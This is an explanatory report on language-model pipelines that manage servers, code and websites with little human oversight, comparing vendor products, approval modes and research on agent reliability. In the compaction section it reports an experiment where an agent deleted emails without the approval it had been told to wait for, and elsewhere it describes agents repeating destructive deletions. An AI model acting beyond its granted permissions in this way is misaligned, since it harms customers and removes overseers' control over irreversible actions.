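# AI Pipelines That Administer Servers, Write Code and Edit Websites With Little Human Oversight

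## What these systems are and what work they are given

Hosting companies and software firms now sell programs that use language models to manage a customer's server, code or website. Such a program sends a request to one model, passes the answer to another model or to ordinary software, and then runs commands or changes files on the customer's system. People check few or none of these steps.

These systems involve three parties. The operator is the company or person that runs the software for a customer. The customer owns the server, code or website that the software changes. The model vendor charges a fee per use for access to a language model through a model API, an interface that lets a program send text to the model and get an answer. For example, when Hostinger, a web hosting company, builds a website for a shop owner with models from Anthropic and Google, Hostinger is the operator,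 the shop owner is the customer, and Anthropic and Google are the vendors.

In practice, it is often harder to separate the operator from the other parties. Cloudflare, which runs network services for other companies' websites, uses such a system on its own engineers' code, so it is both operator and customer. When a site owner connects Anthropic's chat assistant, Claude, to a site on the hosting service WordPress.com, Anthropic supplies the model and the chat program and WordPress.com supplies the actions, so it is not obvious which company is the operator.

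### Servers, code and websites

A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers, such as a request for a web page. Administrators install, configure and update its programs, and restart them when they stall, mostly by typing commands into a text window called the command line. ManageLM sells a platform that lets them write requests in plain English instead. One example in its documentation is a request to restart nginx, a common web server program, on a machine named web-01. Claude takes the request and passes it on, and a second model, which the customer chose beforehand, writes the commands. The catalogue of tasks includes firewalls, databases, backups, user accounts and email.

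Hostinger has a similar product for people who rent a virtual private server, which is part of a larger machine that behaves like a separate computer. Its agent works inside the server, reading logs, running commands and applying fixes. Hostinger recommends it especially to people new to running a server, which means many of its users could not tell a good command from a harmful one.

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that does simple programming. It fixes bugs, adds small features, writes tests and updates documentation. GitHub stores each software project's code in a repository, a folder that keeps every past version. The agent works on a branch, a parallel version of the code that leaves the main version alone, and can then open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. Each task covers one repository and one branch, and a session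 lasts at most 59 minutes. A schedule or an event, such as a new bug report, can start the agent automatically.

The website example comes from another hosting company, SiteGround, whose agent works on sites built with WordPress, a widely used program for publishing websites. The agent writes and deletes pages and posts, moderates comments, updates WordPress, adds and removes plugins (add-on programs), and edits products and orders in an online shop. According to webhosting.today's *SiteGround auto-installed its AI plugin on 1 million sites* (2026), SiteGround by default installed the plugin that connects customers' sites to this agent, and users rated the plugin 1.1 stars out of 5 within days. The rating probably reflects the uninvited installation as much as the quality of the agent's work.

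Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of this work is done without people. Hostinger's *The Kodee MCP shift* reports more than 914,000 conversations about virtual private servers over six months. Counting only cases with a clear outcome, the company says its assistant, then named Kodee, resolved 91% on its own, while 7% needed a human. A resolved case may not have involved any change to a server.

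### The parts of a pipeline

A pipeline is a sequence of model calls and program steps in which each step's output becomes the next step's input. Each point where this happens is a handover. ManageLM's restart request goes through several handovers, from the customer to Claude, then to ManageLM's central program, then to the model that writes the commands, and finally to the server.

A language model produces only text. To act on anything, it needs a tool call, which is a structured request for a program to run a particular command or query. Red Hat's workshop *System Administration with Agentic AI* has students try this on a live cluster, a group of machines that run programs together. A student types a request for one program's logs, the model turns it into a call to the cluster's interface, and the cluster returns the logs. The student can then ask the model to post those logs to a chat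 channel, which it does by including them in a second call.

An agent is a language model run in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. A longer pipeline also has an orchestrator, the program that selects which model or tool runs next and what input it receives. A pipeline can combine agents with fixed steps, so one stage may be a single model call and the next an agent that takes forty actions before passing anything on.

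Production is the live system that real users depend on, and staging is a copy for trials. A crash or an error message makes a problem visible, but a silent error is a wrong output that raises no error message and that the next step treats as valid. For example, a model might write a flawless configuration file for the wrong website. The server would accept the file and the pipeline would report success, so the mistake could go unnoticed until someone visited the site.

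Operators have three common defences. An approval gate stops the pipeline until a person accepts the proposed action. A scoped credential is a key or token that permits only named actions on named resources, so an agent that edits blog posts cannot delete the database. cPanel, which makes a control panel for hosting servers, advertises this kind of limited and logged access for agents. Rollback returns a system to its state before a change. Hostinger advises taking a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole server, before major changes, which makes rollback possible.

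### Why chain several models

The most obvious reason to use different models for different tasks is price. Vendors charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and their strongest models cost the most. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a pipeline that reviews changes to the company's code before they are merged. Up to seven specialised reviewers examine a change, and a coordinator weighs their findings. Cloudflare reserves the top models, at the time Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, for the coordinator. Mid-priced models check security, performance and code quality, and a lighter one, Kimi K2.5, checks documentation. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, but any change to security-sensitive files gets the full set, however short it is.

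The second reason is specialisation. Cloudflare's engineers first gave the whole change to one model with a general instruction to find bugs, and it returned vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that didn't exist. Narrow instructions worked better, especially those about what to leave out. For example, the security reviewer is told to ignore theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. This supports using several calls, but not necessarily several models, since one model could fill all seven roles.

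Hostinger argues for mixing models from different vendors. Among the models available in late 2025, its developers preferred Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the first draft of a website and Google's Gemini 3 for later fixes, though they avoided Gemini for simple changes because it was slower. The company credits the mixture with a 25% cut in response time. It also reports that automatic repairs succeeded 80% of the time with Gemini 3, up from 50% with Gemini 2.5, but this compares two models from the same vendor, so it is not evidence about whether mixing vendors helps.

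Another model can also check the others' work. Cloudflare's coordinator merges duplicate findings, drops those that look false or trivial, and checks uncertain ones against the source code. Using a second vendor also provides a backup. Cloudflare can switch off a failing vendor for every running review with one setting, and Hostinger sells a router that gives a customer's programs access to more than 20 models through one key, with a built-in fallback.

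A pipeline can also use two models for privacy rather than quality. ManageLM recommends running the model that writes the commands on the customer's own hardware, so that commands and data stay there. A customer who does this and still talks to the system through Claude is using two models.

Each model added to a pipeline means another handover, and it can introduce a silent error or catch one made by an earlier model.

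### From scripts to agents

Automation of this work is much older than language models. Administrators have long saved repeated commands in scripts and kept runbooks, which are fixed procedures, written or programmed, for known operational problems. Configuration management tools such as Puppet and Ansible then let them apply one description of a setup to many machines. Infrastructure as code extended the idea to whole data centres, with files that describe the wanted servers and networks and a tool that makes the changes. A tool such as Terraform works out the sequence of requests that takes a cloud system from its current state to the one in the file (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025, *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*).

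In all these methods a person writes the text and can read it before it runs, whereas a language model writes new commands for each request. Yang and colleagues used models of the GPT-4 generation to build a prototype agent for each of the main ways to control a cloud. They found that the agents were promising on small tasks but tended to fail on longer ones.

Connecting a model to a real system used to take custom work for each combination of model and system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in late 2024, gives services a common format for listing the actions a model can call. Hostinger's *Manage your VPS by chatting with AI* compares MCP to a universal adapter and says it let an assistant that could previously only give advice perform about 200 server actions.

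Agents also moved from reading websites to editing them. WordPress.com gave agents read-only access in October 2025. It added 19 writing operations the following March, according to webhosting.today's *WordPress.com gives AI agents write access to your site* (2026). Between those dates, WordPress' *From Abilities to AI Agents* (2026) introduced an official adapter that presents a site's functions as MCP tools. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer agents for operating and troubleshooting cloud systems.

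### How little oversight is minimal

"Little human oversight" covers several quite different arrangements, and products differ in where they put the person.

Under the strictest oversight, a person approves each action. WordPress.com launched its writing operations this way, according to The Next Web (2026). CMSWire's *WordPress.com Enables AI Agents to Write, Manage Content* reports that new posts start as drafts, deleted pages stay recoverable for 30 days, and the agent has only the rights of the user who connects it, so a contributor's agent cannot publish. But site owners can choose whether the agent asks before every change or goes ahead on its own, according to Anthropic's directory entry for the connection, *WordPress*.

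A looser arrangement requires approval only for risky actions. Hostinger's agent shows a confirmation card before it deletes a record or makes a purchase. SiteGround's agent has a switch named Power Mode that is off by default, and the agent pauses when a request needs Power Mode.

The companies disagree about which actions count as risky. Elementor's *Undo changes*, a help page for the agent of a popular website-building tool, lists eleven irreversible actions, all of them deletions of things such as pages, media, menus, users and themes. SiteGround's *What Does Power Mode Do in the AI Agent for WordPress?* also covers bulk edits, such as changing every post title at once, which delete nothing but are tedious to repair by hand. Neither approach clearly covers small edits that are easy to reverse but still do harm. For example, a wrong price on a product page takes seconds to correct, but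 customers may have ordered at that price in the meantime.

Elsewhere a person reviews the results after the agent has finished. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* describes a developer who reads the diff, a line-by-line comparison of old and new code, and then creates the pull request. The changes sit on a branch, so this review happens before they reach production. When a person reviews a website's activity log instead, the changes may already have been live for hours or days, which makes a big difference to the customer.

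At the most autonomous end, ManageLM's documented process from request to result has no step that waits for a person. A program checks each command against a list of permitted commands and rejects any that aren't on it, and scheduled tasks can run unattended. The customer normally approves each new server when it joins the system, but a bulk installation option skips this approval. That option also copies a template machine's permissions, including administrator rights, to every server that runs the installation command.

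## How a customer's request becomes a change on a live server

Suppose a toy shop with a WordPress site writes to its hosting company: "Please move our site to a newer PHP version and put our Christmas hours on the home page. We open 10 to 6 until 23 December and 10 to 2 on Christmas Eve. Don't touch the live site before we close at six tonight." PHP is the programming language that WordPress and its plugins run on, and the hosting company keeps several versions of it on each server. The shop's site uses version 7.4, which no longer gets security fixes, and the target is 8.4.

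### Twelve calls

The hosting company's pipeline handles the message with twelve model calls.

1. Sorting the request. The orchestrator sends the message to a small, cheap model, along with a list of request types. The model returns a short record with two jobs, a PHP upgrade and a page edit, and one condition, the six o'clock rule. A program saves the record and looks up the shop's account.
2. Planning. A strong, expensive model gets the record, the account details and a list of available operations, and returns an ordered plan. A program rejects any step that names an operation missing from the list.
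3. Inspecting the server. A mid-priced model handles routine steps like this one. It gets the first step of the plan and descriptions of a few read-only tools, and it returns several tool calls. A program runs them and finds PHP 7.4, eleven active plugins and a nightly stock import that starts PHP 7.4 by its full file path.
4. Backing up. The same model gets the inspection results and returns a call for a backup of the files and the database. A program makes the backup, tests that the archive opens and stores its number. This step needs no judgement, so a fixed script could do it for less money.
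5. Upgrading the staging copy. The mid-priced model gets the name of the staging copy and the target version, and returns a call that sets the copy to PHP 8.4. A program makes the change and requests the copy's home page, which fails to load.
6. Reading the error. The strong model gets the last 40 lines of the error log and the plugin list. It returns a diagnosis: the store-locator plugin uses `create_function`, a function that PHP 8 removed. A program searches the plugin's folder and finds the function in one file.
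7. Repairing the plugin. A model that is good at code gets that file, the diagnosis and an instruction to change nothing else. It returns replacement lines, which a program writes to the staging copy before it runs a syntax check.
8. Testing. From a list of the site's pages, the mid-priced model returns requests to open the home page, a product page, the contact form and the checkout. A program opens them and records any errors.
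9. Switching production. The mid-priced model gets the test results and the six o'clock rule. It returns two calls, one to copy the repaired file to the live site and one to change the live PHP version. A program holds both until six and then runs them. An operator that wanted an approval gate would probably put it here.
10. Writing the text. A model with a good prose style, perhaps from a second vendor, gets the opening hours and the current home page, and returns two sentences. A program compares the times in them with the times in the customer's message.
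11. Publishing. The mid-priced model gets the two sentences and the page's layout, and returns a call that inserts the text below the shop's name. A program saves the page and clears the stored copy that visitors would otherwise still receive.
12. Checking and reporting. A program reads the live PHP version, the home page and the error log afresh. A strong model that did none of the earlier work gets these readings and the customer's original message. It returns a verdict and a reply to the shop, and a program either sends the reply or reopens the job.

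The whole output of call 5 is a few lines of text:

```json
{
  "tool": "set_php_version",
  "arguments": {
    "site": "toyshop-staging",
    "version": "8.4"
  }
}
```

The program checks that the tool exists and that the shop owns the site, makes the change and returns this:

```json
{
  "status": "ok",
  "previous_version": "7.4",
  "current_version": "8.4",
  "home_page_http_status": 500
}
```

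The "ok" refers only to the version change. The 500 on the last line is the standard web code for a server error, and it means the staging site no longer works. If the tool's programmer had left that line out, the pipeline could have counted the step as a success and broken the live site at six.

*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a study of what coding agents cost. A configuration file gave a server the name of a password variable instead of the password, so GitHub refused every request. The agent still called its tools and finished part of the task at an ordinary cost, and the record showed no error. Only the agent's closing message mentioned the variable. The researchers had already decided not to rely on agents' own reports, so a program checked the repository for the finished work after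 each run.

Call 12 follows the same principle, though a model still makes the final judgment. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of checker with human judges on 120 desktop tasks. A program that read the state of the software agreed with the humans on 113 tasks, while a model that judged from screenshots and the agent's record agreed on 95. The model tended to miss small errors, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells. Where a program can test a fact directly, such as the PHP version, the operator has little reason to use a model.

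### The agent loop

The list counts one call per step, which assumes that no step needs repeating. Inspection, repair and testing often run as agent loops, so the real number of calls could be several dozen.

In the plugin repair, the program that runs the loop, which developers call the scaffolding, sends the model the diagnosis, the instructions and a list of tools. The model returns a call to read the plugin file. The program runs the call, adds the file's contents to the history and sends everything again. The model then returns an edit. The program applies it and runs the syntax check, which finds a missing bracket. The program adds the error message to the history, the model returns a corrected edit, and the check passes. The loop ends when the model returns ordinary text instead of a tool call, or when the program reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

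The limit matters because a failing agent can keep running for a long time. In Alier Forment's study, the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run.

Long loops are also expensive because the program resends the history at every step. If the instructions and tool list take *F* tokens and each step adds *a* tokens to the history, then *n* steps send a total of *nF* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool list, 1,000 tokens per step and 20 steps, the total is 290,000 tokens, although the last request contains only 24,000. Vendors often charge less for the repeated part.

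### What the orchestrator keeps between calls

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the orchestrator has to supply whatever call 9 needs from call 1. It keeps a record of the job, called the pipeline's state, typically in a database. For the toy shop, the state holds the customer's message, the plan, the status of each step, the backup's number and the output of every tool.

For each call, the orchestrator selects which parts of the record to send to the model. The writing model in call 10 gets the opening hours but not the error log. This saves money and keeps irrelevant text out of the request, but somebody had to decide in advance what each step would need. If the selection for call 9 left out the six o'clock rule, the model could return sensible commands and the program would run them at three in the afternoon.

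The orchestrator also has to record each action before and after it happens. If the connection fails in between, the record doesn't show whether the change went through, and a second attempt may repeat it. That is harmless when the action sets PHP to 8.4, but a repeated refund pays the customer twice.

A fixed format makes a handover easier to check. In *DevOps Meets AI* (2024), Harness, a company that sells software delivery tools, had models write 115 configuration steps. When the chain included an agent that checked the format, every output had a valid format. The result is modest because the checker and the test looked for the same fault, and because newer models have replaced the ones tested. A format check also can't catch a correctly formatted step that does the wrong thing without raising an error.

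Even an accurate record goes out of date when someone else changes the same system. Li and colleagues describe two agents working on one virtual machine. The first must delete it, and the second must replace it by deleting and recreating it. If the second agent deletes the machine first, the first agent's request fails because the machine is gone. The first agent keeps trying and eventually deletes the replacement, so the customer loses a machine that someone wanted even though both agents followed their instructions. Li's group is building a layer that checks every request against a shared record of resources and pending changes before the request reaches the cloud provider.

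### What a shortened log loses

A server upgrade can produce thousands of lines of log. A model accepts only a limited amount of input, its context window, and it recalls details less accurately as the input grows, which Anthropic's developer guide calls context rot. Agents therefore shorten their history during long jobs, a process called compaction. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the program pauses the agent, has a model summarise the history and continues with the summary instead of the full history. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that later calls to the model omit whatever the summary left out. An agent can still recover a fact by rereading a file, but only if the fact is in a file and something prompts the agent to look.

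A summary has to leave things out before anyone knows which of them will matter. *KVMem* (2026) expresses this formally, writing *C*(*H*) for the summary of a history *H*. Two different histories can have the same summary, *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), and then nobody can use the summary to answer a question on which they differ. Suppose the toy shop's inspection is summarized as "PHP 7.4, eleven plugins, no faults". The summary would be the same with or without the nightly stock import. If the server does run the import, it will stop when the hosting company removes PHP 7.4, perhaps months later, and by then few people would connect the failure with the upgrade.

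Compaction is more likely to lose the six o'clock rule than the plan. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that an agent's goal and progress survive compaction because the agent can reread its files, whereas a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost if the summary omits it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reproduced this failure in an experiment based on a reported incident. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. The agent complied until the summary omitted that condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. It then deleted emails without approval.

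One remedy is to store rules separately and add them to every relevant call, as the toy shop's pipeline does in call 9. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a tool that extracts such rules from the conversation and keeps them apart from the summary. Anthropic's guide also suggests deleting old tool results, which are often bulky and easy to fetch again, and saving notes outside the conversation. Saving everything may not help much, since *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* found that writing the full history to a file before compaction did not consistently beat an ordinary summary. Perhaps agents seldom search for something if the summary doesn't hint that it exists.

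### Four ways of acting on a cloud system

The toy shop's pipeline uses tools that its hosting company wrote. A pipeline that manages rented cloud servers for a larger customer can use any of four interfaces. With a programming interface, the model writes code, such as Python, that calls the provider's library. On the command line, it writes short commands. With infrastructure as code, it writes files for a tool such as Terraform. In a web portal, it clicks buttons and fills in forms. All four lead to the same underlying requests to the provider but differ in how much the model has to write and in what it gets back.

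In June 2025 Yang and colleagues compared their four prototype agents, one for each interface, on virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. They gave all four the same kinds of tasks. Three tasks were to create machines, from a single one to three behind a load balancer, which spreads traffic among them. The researchers tried each creation task eight times with different wording. Three more tasks changed existing machines, and five asked for information such as a machine's status or disks. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets.

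| Interface | Creating | Changing | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | 67% (4.5) | 67% (2.0) | 80% (1.25) |
| Command line | 100% (1.6) | 67% (3.0) | 80% (1.0) |
| Infrastructure as code | 100% (2.0) | 33% (5.0) | 40% (2.5) |
| Web portal | 33% (46.0) | 67% (20.0) | 100% (2.75) |

The portal agent did badly at creating machines because every click changed the page and required another decision, which added chances for error. It did well at monitoring because the portal displays the answer after a few clicks. The infrastructure-as-code agent did badly at monitoring because Terraform files describe what should exist and contain little about what is happening now. The full description of the existing system also did not fit into the model's context window. But this agent did best at converting a machine to a cheaper type, which requires deleting and recreating it. It only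 had to change one attribute, and Terraform handled the deletion and recreation, while the other agents failed when they tried to save the old machine's disk image.

These percentages are based on very few tasks. In a category with three tasks, a single task could account for the gap between 33% and 67%. The table also partly compares models, because the portal agent ran on GPT-4o and the others on a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had adapted for Azure. The explanations for the failures will probably stay valid longer than the ranking.

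Agents that work through a screen have become much better since then. Wei and colleagues tested newer models on 343 desktop tasks that an agent could do by clicking or through the command line. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73.0% by clicking and 67.2% through the command line, and GPT-5.4 completed 75.2% by clicking. The command line was still much faster. Sonnet took 141 seconds per task with it and 622 by clicking, while GPT-5.4 took 288 by clicking. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) compared agents on 45 phone tasks that the researchers had chosen to favour commands. Every command-line agent beat every screen-based agent and took about half as many steps. Neither study used a cloud portal, where a wrong click can delete a server.

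Older tests on infrastructure as code were less encouraging. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Amazon's cloud division, tested 20 models on 100 edits to existing infrastructure code. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 34% entirely right. That model dates from early 2025, and each model had only one attempt at each edit, whereas an agent would normally be able to read an error and try again.

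Agents can now also act through MCP instead of typing commands, and Li and colleagues report that infrastructure-as-code products are adding it. The format alone can change what an agent does. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) offered the same operations both as MCP tools and as commands, and the agents' behaviour diverged in 94.3% of 2,004 paired runs. Neither format was consistently better. The small model Qwen3-14B scored 20.1 with tools and 56.7 with commands in a simulated household, but 64.4 with tools and 59.5 with commands in a simulated web shop.

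Cost depends even more on the scaffolding, the program that surrounds the model. Alier Forment and colleagues gave agents one task of six operations on a GitHub repository. With the same scaffolding and model, MCP runs cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as command-line runs. The two simplest scaffoldings, which don't support MCP, completed every run and cost between a twenty-eighth and a fifth as much as the others did on the command line. An operator would learn more from testing its own combination of model, scaffolding and tools than from a general ranking of interfaces. Yang and colleagues recommend combining interfaces but warn that a change made through the portal can leave Terraform's record of the system out of date, and a later Terraform run could then undo the change.

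### NVIDIA's hierarchy of agents

NVIDIA makes the graphics processors (GPUs) that train most large AI models. It also runs large clusters of them and needs to know when fans fail, temperatures rise or jobs crash. *Optimizing Data Center Performance with AI Agents and the OODA Loop Strategy* describes LLo11yPop, a working internal NVIDIA system that chains several models to let engineers ask about such problems in plain English. All the evidence on how well it worked comes from NVIDIA and its staff.

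The agents form a hierarchy like a company's. At the top, an orchestrator receives a question, such as why jobs failed on one provider's clusters, and chooses an analyst agent for that subject. The analyst turns the broad question into specific ones. Retrieval agents below it translate these into database queries, and the results return as an answer and a graph. The hierarchy also has action agents, which arrange a response, and task agents, which carry it out. NVIDIA used the largest models at the top, where a request needs the most context, smaller models for narrow subjects, and models trained on code for the queries. The post names Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 405B, which was then new, so the design dates from about 2024.

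One agent only detects questions outside the system's subject, because the models made up more answers without it. The team also ran more than 200 tests on every new version. A model may answer the same question with "three" or "3.00", so a second and usually stronger model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

In *Designing AI Platforms for Reliability*, a conference talk in San Francisco, the project's founder, Aaron Erickson, described its limits. The retrieval agents could read the databases but not write to them. The action agents sent recommendations to engineers through the chat program Slack or the ticket system Jira, and people decided what to do. Errors accumulated from level to level, so the higher agents tended to be wrong more often. When someone asked for "zombie nodes", the engineers' slang for machines that had stopped responding properly, the system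 guessed at the meaning until the team supplied examples.

In a second talk with the same title, Erickson said that simpler database tables and queries often raised accuracy from about 70% to the upper nineties. Errors rose when the orchestrator had to choose among 50 agents with similar descriptions. For recurring questions, such as how many GPUs a cluster has, the team wrote a fixed query and had the model fill in only the values. InfoQ's *QConAI NY 2025* (2025) reports that his main conclusion was to combine models with fixed program steps, as the toy shop's pipeline does.

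The team had hoped that LLo11yPop would eventually repair clusters automatically, but Erickson said, "We didn't get all the way there." NVIDIA has since moved the team to other work. When the company later needed something similar, one engineer used MCP and other newer tools to rebuild in about six hours what had first taken five months. The rebuild shows that connecting models to data has become much easier, but Erickson did not claim that the new version repairs anything by itself. The toy shop's imaginary pipeline goes further than LLo11yPop did, because it rewrites a plugin and changes a live server.

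## Four views on how much the system should do alone

NVIDIA's LLo11yPop recommended repairs for people to make. Amazon and Microsoft now sell agents that can make the repairs themselves, and the companies and researchers who build, buy and study such agents disagree about when agents should do so. Some would let an agent act alone within set limits. Others want the agent to propose an action and a person to decide. A third group would change the cloud so that it blocks or reverses a bad action, whether a person or an agent orders it. And some engineers would use fixed procedures for known tasks and one agent instead of several, so that they call models less often. Few companies hold only one of these views, and Amazon sells products that fit each of the first three.

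### Acting alone within set limits

When a live service fails at night, an alert wakes an engineer, who has to find the cause and fix it. In Microsoft's illustration, the investigation takes five minutes and the fix takes another ten, as the engineer opens the Azure portal, finds the right resource, clicks through the confirmations, waits and checks the result. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent to investigate and fix such failures. SRE stands for site reliability engineer, a person who keeps live services running.

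At first, the agent can read the customer's systems but not change them. The customer then grants write access to one resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. Microsoft recommends subscription-wide access only for development and testing. Whatever access the customer grants, the agent never runs delete or remove commands, never runs commands on Azure's store of passwords and keys, and can't modify a resource that has a read-only lock. Otherwise it can run any Azure command that its permissions cover, such as restarting a program, resizing a machine or giving another account new permissions, so it can still do harm without running a delete command.

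The customer also chooses a mode for each type of incident and each scheduled task. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to press Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change at once and reports afterwards.

Microsoft gives an example of an alert at 3:47 a.m. about high memory use in a production program. The agent finds that memory use has reached 94% after climbing for about two hours. It sees no recent code changes, recalls that a restart solved a similar problem in January and recommends another one. After the restart, memory use drops to 42%. Microsoft says this happens "while you sleep", but the example is set in Review mode, where someone has to be awake to approve the restart. Autonomous mode doesn't require that approval, which is much of the case for letting the agent act alone at night.

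Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, uses the same argument to promote its DevOps Agent, named for the combined work of developing and operating software. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* (2026) reports that AWS previewed the agent in late 2025 and released it the following spring. AWS calls it an "always-on, autonomous on-call engineer" that starts work as soon as an alert arrives, whether at 2 a.m. or at the busiest hour. In a demonstration by AWS, the agent took four minutes to trace a burst of server errors to a recent code change that had overloaded a database. It then posted its diagnosis to the engineers' chat, identifying the change and suggesting either adding database capacity or rolling back the change.

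The results from customers are encouraging but limited. According to AWS, the online university WGU used the agent to resolve a production fault in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. The agent traced the fault to one program's settings and found internal documentation that the staff hadn't discovered. However, AWS picked this incident to promote its product. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, cites figures from the preview showing that the agent cut the time to resolve a fault by up to 75% and found the cause with 94% accuracy. Even at 94%, about one diagnosis in seventeen would be wrong, which matters more when an agent acts on the diagnosis than when an engineer reads it first.

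The agent is also fairly cheap. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, gives AWS's price as $0.498 per minute of agent time. A four-minute investigation would cost about $2 and a full hour about $30, which is less than an hour of an experienced engineer's time costs in many countries. The customer saves less if an engineer still has to be on call for faults the agent can't handle.

People also make mistakes and forget to write down what they did. In Microsoft's comparison, a manual fix may depend on the one engineer who knows how to do it, and the team can only hope that engineer documented the change. The agent logs every action with its time, reason and result. This is a good argument for logging, but a team could log manual changes too. Customers would learn more from a comparison of how often engineers and the agent choose the wrong fix, which Microsoft doesn't provide.

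Microsoft itself accepts much of the case for more oversight. It recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous mode for staging systems, daily health checks and cost reports. It advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous mode only for the kinds of incident where they consistently approve the proposals.

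The default settings don't match this advice. A new agent starts in Review mode, but an incident plan or scheduled task can have its own mode that overrides this, and Microsoft lists Autonomous as the default for both. A customer who writes a plan for production incidents and overlooks the setting could get Autonomous mode, the opposite of what Microsoft recommends. Review mode also covers only changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails or post to a chat channel without asking unless the customer adds separate controls.

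### The agent proposes and a person decides

AWS's agent mostly investigates when acting without being asked, although AWS advertises it as autonomous. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes an agent that responds to an incident by reading logs, measurements and recent code changes, then names a probable cause and proposes a plan to fix it. Once a week, it also looks for patterns in past incidents and recommends ways to prevent more.

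Some of these unasked steps involve decisions. When a new alert arrives, the agent decides within seconds whether it belongs to an investigation already under way, typically one from the last 20 minutes, according to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*. It compares the affected components, their region and the timing. If it wrongly attaches a second fault to the first, nobody investigates the second separately until a person notices and unlinks it, so even an agent that changes nothing can delay a repair.

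AWS has been much slower to let the agent change anything. Its earlier guidance told customers to grant only read permissions. The first write permissions arrived in August 2026. Takayama (2026) remarked in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* that every earlier permission update he had followed had only extended what the agent could read. In *What's new*, AWS calls the new operations directed actions because a person has to ask for them explicitly. Those that create or modify resources are off by default.

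Even when a customer turns them on, the agent pauses before an action that needs higher permissions, sends a request and resumes when it receives a decision to approve or reject, according to AWS's *ApprovalAction*. The log links both the approval and the action to the person who approved it. AWS's *Document history* records that in December 2026 AWS renamed the product AWS Ops Agent and added instructions for running a repair plan one stage at a time, stopping it partway and rolling back its changes.

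Having a person approve each fix keeps most of the speed. Finding the cause of a fault can take an hour or more, but approving a restart takes seconds if the right person is available. WGU's agent saved time by finding the cause, so the university would probably have saved nearly as much with a person approving the fix. An engineer may also know things that aren't in the logs, for example that memory use is rising because of a planned data import that will finish in ten minutes.

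CloudKeeper, a company that helps businesses manage their clouds, tried DevOps Agent and similarly concluded that it is best suited to helping people investigate and decide. But CloudKeeper's staff started every investigation by hand, so they didn't see how the agent responds to alerts on its own.

Another argument for approval gates is accountability, because at least a named person made the decision. daily.dev reports that news of the agent's release made readers worry about who would be accountable when an agent acts alone in production. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), Delta Air Lines runs its agents under human supervision and also built a switch that cuts off an agent's traffic within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a set threshold.

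How much a person decides depends on which step needs their approval. AWS shows customers how to connect DevOps Agent to Kiro, its coding agent. DevOps Agent investigates an incident and writes a repair plan. Kiro takes the plan as its instructions and, without asking any questions, edits the code or infrastructure template and opens a pull request. A developer reviews the request, and merging it starts the deployment. The change may be correctly written but fix the wrong problem. To notice, the developer would have to check the investigation as well as the code, which takes much longer than reading the diff.

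Supporters of human approval have to accept slower repairs at night and a lot of routine clicking. Microsoft's suggestion to automate whatever a customer consistently approves makes sense, since someone approving the same restart for the fortieth time probably gives it little thought. But an unusual fault can look like a familiar one at first, and no person would then review the repair before the system makes it.

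### Limits in the infrastructure

Li and colleagues think better judgement, from an agent or a person, would leave part of the problem unsolved. In a large company, one team repairs the network, another adds machines when traffic rises and a third sets security rules. Each team knows its own goal but sees only part of the shared system. The cloud provider sees every request but not its purpose. People work around this by agreeing on times for changes, deciding what goes first and cleaning up when changes conflict.

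An agent has to guess at this coordination from incomplete information. Li's group argues that the cloud should provide it, rather than leaving agents to reconstruct it by reasoning. A better model can make better plans and recover from more failures, but it still depends on the information the system provides. When a provider rejects a request today, the error may not show whether the agent's information was out of date, the customer had reached a quota or another agent was changing the same resource. An agent that guesses wrong may repeat a harmful request, as in the earlier example of two agents deleting and recreating one virtual machine.

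The group tested CloudWeaver, its layer for checking requests, on six Azure operations. Running them all at once took 18.33 seconds, but one failed. Running them one after another took 33.03 seconds. CloudWeaver completed all six in 25.55 seconds by delaying only the operations that conflicted. This small trial tested whether the layer can prevent collisions, and it provides little evidence about whether the layer can stop a destructive command that doesn't conflict with another operation.

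This view is attractive because the protection doesn't depend on who or what sends a request. A cloud that refuses bad requests protects the customer from mistakes by agents, scripts and engineers, even when nobody is available to approve anything. Azure's ban on delete commands is only a partial example, because it applies only to the agent, and people can still delete things through the portal.

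AWS made a broader version of the argument in December 2026, at the end of a year in which several agents caused serious incidents. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes AWS's approach as "Trust in Depth", by analogy with the security practice of layering defences. One new service gives each agent, and any agents it starts, a verifiable identity with its own credentials, so an administrator can set different permissions for each.

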